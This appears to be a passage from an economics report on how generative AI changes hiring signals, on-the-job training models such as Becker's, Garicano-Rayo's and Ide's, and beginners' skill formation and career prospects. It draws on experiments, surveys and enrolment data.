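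The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied proposals on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short contracts. Before language models became common, employers were willing to pay more for workers whose proposals were closely tailored to the job, but afterwards they weren't. Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to simulate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

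Those percentages come from a simulation, and they depend on how well employers can judge ability in other ways. On a freelance website, the proposal is a large part of what an employer sees. A company that interviews every finalist should be affected less, although a weak applicant with a polished letter may still take a stronger applicant's interview place.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a labour platform that gave applicants a tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored. Access to the tool raised the chance that an employer would start a chat with the applicant by 0.38 percentage points, on a base of 7.37%, but the researchers call this result only suggestive. After the tool arrived, the link between a tailored letter and a reply roughly halved, and employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories.

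Help with writing doesn't always make applications less informative. Emma van Inwegen, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment on an online labour market with nearly half a million new jobseekers, and gave some of them software that corrected their CVs. Employers hired those people 8% more often, at wages about 10% higher, and were no less satisfied with their work. The researchers suggest that clear writing lets an employer see skills the applicant already has. A CV with fewer mistakes is easier to read, whereas a tailored letter was useful mainly because it took effort to write. That probably explains why the studies of CVs and letters reached different results, though the CV software also predates chatbots that can invent a plausible career.

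Employers are not well placed to tell which applications were generated by AI. In NACE's spring survey, 43% said they had detected such applications and 35% weren't sure whether they had. Only 20% used tools to look for them, so much of this detection must be guesswork. Wrong guesses could hurt applicants who didn't use AI but whose writing resembles a chatbot's.

The Belgian bank BNP Paribas Fortis, in *AI on the Labour Market*, cites a simulation of AI screening in which candidates whose CVs were written by the same language model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates who wrote their own. If real screening software behaves like this, some applicants benefit from AI with no skill beyond choosing the right chatbot.

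### What employers rely on instead

Nearly 70% of the employers in NACE's autumn survey said they used skills-based hiring, judging applicants more by what they can do than by their degree or grades. In the spring, 82% wanted graduates to back up the skills on their CV with examples rather than just list them. For AI skills, an applicant might write "used Claude to check 400 survey answers and found 30 it had miscoded". A chatbot can invent that sentence too, but an interviewer can ask the applicant about it.

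Some employers ask applicants to record answers to set questions and use software to assess the recordings. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on this practice. They suggest that AI assessment identifies soft skills and potential that human recruiters miss, and they found several cognitive biases in the recruiters' judgements. If so, AI assessment could help beginners who have little on their CVs.

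The evidence on credentials is mixed. According to the website UX Tigers, a University of California, Los Angeles, study of 2.26 million freelance contracts found that clients in AI-exposed occupations now give less weight to workers' skills and credentials. That would make sense if AI made workers' output more alike, so that the choice of worker mattered less. This result seems to conflict with Cui and colleagues' finding that employers turned to work histories. Both findings come from freelance work, where a bad choice affects only one contract. An employer filling a permanent post risks much more and is more likely to want proof.

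Work experience is the most obvious proof of ability, and beginners lack it. If employers give less weight to cover letters and more to past jobs, a graduate with two internships gains an advantage over one who spent the summers waiting tables, even if the second is just as able and uses AI better.

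## First jobs as training, and the effect of having fewer of them

Because first jobs are ports of entry to senior ones, the effects of hiring fewer beginners may outlast the hiring slump.

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to pay for general training. A skill such as analysing a market is useful to any employer, so a firm that teaches it may lose the worker to a rival. Firms usually get round this by having beginners learn while doing simple work that customers pay for. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. The fees cover the associate's salary and the time senior lawyers spend teaching.

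Suppose the market-research firm makes the same bargain with a junior analyst for two years.

| Over two years | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst's work adds | $170,000 | $130,000 |
| Salary and other costs | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Senior staff's time spent teaching | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Firm's gain or loss | +$10,000 | -$30,000 |

Suppose also that the training used to add $150,000 to what the analyst would produce over the rest of a career, and now adds $250,000 because experts get more out of AI. The training would still be worth doing if the analyst accepted $30,000 less in pay, but a graduate with rent due and no savings can't do that. Banks don't lend against skills that a borrower hasn't yet learned, and a promise to repay the firm later is hard to enforce, so the firm hires nobody.

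### Garicano and Rayo's model

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model this bargain over a whole period of training, with one expert and one trainee. The trainee has no money and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The expert therefore teaches slowly, always holding back enough to make staying worthwhile, and keeps the value of the trainee's work in the meantime.

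Luis Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that AI has two opposite effects on this arrangement. It raises the floor, because a trainee who knows less than the AI produces nothing of value, and the expert gets no return for teaching up to that level. It also raises the ceiling, because a fully trained person produces more with AI and so has more to learn. If the ceiling is more than about 2.718 (the mathematical constant e) times the floor, training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and may no longer be worth starting.

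A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose the trainee works for living costs alone, a fully trained worker produces X a year on top of those costs, and r is the interest rate. Staying has to be worth at least as much to the trainee as leaving, so a trainee with t years left can know at most enough to produce X·e^(−rt) a year. If training lasts T years, the work done during training is worth T·X·e^(−rT) to the expert when it starts. That value is largest when T = 1/r, so the trainee starts at X/e, or about 37% of an expert's output. AI that can do less than this on its own doesn't disrupt the training.

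With an interest rate of 20% and a trained worker who produces $50,000 a year, training lasts five years and brings the expert about $92,000. If AI alone can produce $30,000 a year, the trainee has to start from that level, so training lasts about two and a half years and brings in $77,000. An expert who has to spend $80,000 to recruit and settle in a trainee would have taken one on before AI but wouldn't now. If AI also raises a trained worker's output to $75,000, however, training lasts more than four and a half years and brings in $137,000. Training is safe when a trained worker produces more than e (about 2.7) times what AI produces alone, but it can still pay below that, as it does here at a ratio of 2.5.

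The model leaves out factors that could sustain training, such as a firm's reputation for teaching well or a worker's wish to stay near colleagues. It also counts only the expert's profit. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that the model has no externality, meaning no cost to people outside the bargain.

### Ide's model

Such a loss is central to the model in Ide's (2025) *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. In it, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts differ in skill, and a novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked beside. The best experts each pass their methods to several novices, so every generation knows more than the last.

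When AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Those who no longer get a place with the best experts train with less skilled ones, and later pass on what they learned there. Growth slows even though every novice still has a job. Pay can't fall below zero, so novices can't offer the best experts enough to make it worth keeping those places open.

Ide gives a formula for output with the new automation relative to output without it, t periods later:

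relative output = (m/h)^Δ × s^(θ−1) × s^(θt)

Here m/h is how productive machines are relative to novices, Δ is the amount of work machines newly take over, s is the share of novice places per expert that remains, and θ measures how far the best experts outclass the rest. In Ide's illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices, Δ and θ are both 0.5, and the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2, so s is about 0.71. Output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without the automation. It then falls by 16% a period relative to that baseline, so the gain is gone after three periods, or about 30 years if a period is a decade, as the discount rate implies. Ide chose these values to show the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

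The same model gives the opposite result if AI creates new tasks that need novices, or if it saves experts so much time on supervision that they can run more projects and take on more novices. Automating tasks that taught novices nothing also does no harm. Ide thinks the evidence so far fits the pessimistic case better, but concedes that nobody has tracked where the displaced juniors go. Press reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

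The result is more mixed in a model by Afrouzi and colleagues, where people learn by doing tasks and later, as managers, use AI to create new tasks for the next entrants. When there is a lot to learn on the job, cheaper AI can either lead to more new tasks and more learning or remove the tasks from which people learn, depending on which of two states the economy settles into. Each firm ignores its effect on the general supply of skill, so Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks. They reject a tax on AI itself because it would discourage both automation and new tasks.

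Ide's model also assumes that beginners learn only from experts. If an AI assistant can teach them, having fewer jobs alongside good experts would matter less.

### Whether beginners learn less when they use AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used, for writing programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a gap the researchers put at 17%, and was not significantly faster on the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

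The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
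| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to work. The researchers had also told participants to finish as fast as they could.

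Students showed a similar pattern in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), in which 55 computing undergraduates worked on three short programming problems using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems, against 69% for the web search group, but remembered less about them immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Many of the memory questions were about details of the solutions, so the test partly measured whether students remembered code they hadn't written.

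*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews larger trials. In one trial of about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, those who practised with a version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Another group used the same model set up to give hints instead of answers, and showed no detectable loss on the exam. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. This experiment was part of a series with 1,222 participants. Fan reports that people in the series did worse after losing the assistant, mainly those who had asked it for solutions.

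AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had the AI explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and advised them. Most of the skills measured improved by about one standard deviation.

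So how people use the tool seems to matter more than whether they have it. But only the trials that compared hints with answers, or one kind of feedback with another, assigned how people used the tool at random. All the trials lasted hours or months, while a first job lasts years. Nearly all the tests also took the AI away, which an employer won't normally do. An analyst who always has an assistant may not need to remember how to build a table, but does need to notice when the assistant has built it wrongly. Finding errors was the skill in which the programmers without AI had gained most.

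Evidence from real workplaces is thin. In the study of customer-support agents described earlier, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster during its outages than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is less encouraging. Most of the 13 junior software developers interviewed thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something. They still asked about the project's conventions, the client's rules and the design of the system, which is tacit knowledge they can't get from a chatbot. Juniors could learn faster if seniors use the time saved to discuss those things, but if the conversations just become rarer, Ide's concern applies inside the firm as well.

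### Employers that are hiring more beginners

Some companies have announced that they will hire more juniors because of AI. In February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including in jobs that people expect AI to take over. IBM had first rewritten the jobs so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers, and junior human-resources staff would step in where a chatbot fell short. LaMoreaux argued that a company that stops recruiting beginners will later have to hire its middle managers from competitors at a higher cost.

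That argument resolves Becker's problem for a firm that fills its senior posts from within and keeps most of the people it trains. It works less well for a small agency whose best analysts leave after three years. The promise is also hard for outsiders to check, because IBM didn't say how many beginners it had been hiring. If that number was very low, tripling it might only return hiring to an earlier level.

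The software company Dropbox said it would expand its internship and graduate programmes by 25%, also without giving a baseline. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, set a target of 1,111 interns for 2026. That number can be checked, but an internship lasts a few months and may not lead to a job. All three are technology companies with an interest in appearing confident about AI and people.

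These plans don't yet show up in the Burning Glass Institute's figures on job advertisements, which run to June 2026. Governments could also share the cost. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. In the junior analyst example, a subsidy of just over $30,000 would be enough to make the firm hire.

### Students choosing other subjects

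Students seem to be reacting faster than employers. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, the field lost 18% of its undergraduates and 27% of its graduate students, while undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly. Press reports attribute the fall to AI and the shortage of entry-level coding jobs, but the data don't include students' reasons. Some may have switched to data science, which American statistics count as a separate field.

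The total probably understates the change among new students, since people halfway through a degree tend to finish it. If a department had four equal year groups and the whole 18% fall came from the two newest, each of those two would be 36% smaller. Students in those groups will start graduating in about 2029.

Something similar happened after the technology crash of 2000. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computing fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009, and employers soon complained of shortages. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman had described this cycle among engineers. Students choose a subject based on current jobs and pay but graduate four years later, so graduates tend to be plentiful after a boom and scarce after a slump. If that pattern holds, someone who starts a computing degree now could face less competition in 2030.

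The cycle corrects itself only if firms want beginners again. If they want only experienced developers, a shortage would raise those developers' pay without creating entry-level jobs, and people who never got one couldn't fill the senior jobs. Whether there will be a shortage also depends on AI. Developers who will be experienced in 2036 have to start work about now, and a firm that expects AI to do senior work by then has little reason to train them.

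### Careers that began in a weak job market

Economists have found that graduates who start work in a recession often earn less for years. Lisa Kahn studied white American men who graduated from college between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment when they graduated, they earned 6% to 7% less at first, and still about 2.5% less 15 years later. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found a faster recovery in Canada. Graduates there who started work in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, but the gap halved within five years and closed within about ten. In total, they lost nearly half a year's pay. They caught up mainly by moving to better employers, and graduates from the subjects with the best prospects caught up soonest.

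Ide cites research that suggests part of the damage comes from what people fail to learn. New economists who finished their doctorates when universities were hiring few people started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. In Spain, young people who happened to enter the labour market when large firms were hiring earned more for a long time, apparently because they learned more there. Both findings support the idea that where beginners get their first job matters, as well as whether they get one.

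Recessions are an imperfect guide to the effects of AI, however. After a recession, firms reopen the same junior jobs, but an employer that has replaced those jobs with software may not, which could make the effect of AI more lasting. On the other hand, a recession cuts hiring almost everywhere, while the recent losses are concentrated in some occupations, so a graduate can try others. The Canadian graduates recovered because better employers would hire them after a few years elsewhere. Today's equivalent would be a graduate who spends three years in a less exposed job and then gets hired as an analyst. Few of the first graduates affected, the class of 2023, have been working long enough to show how often that happens.
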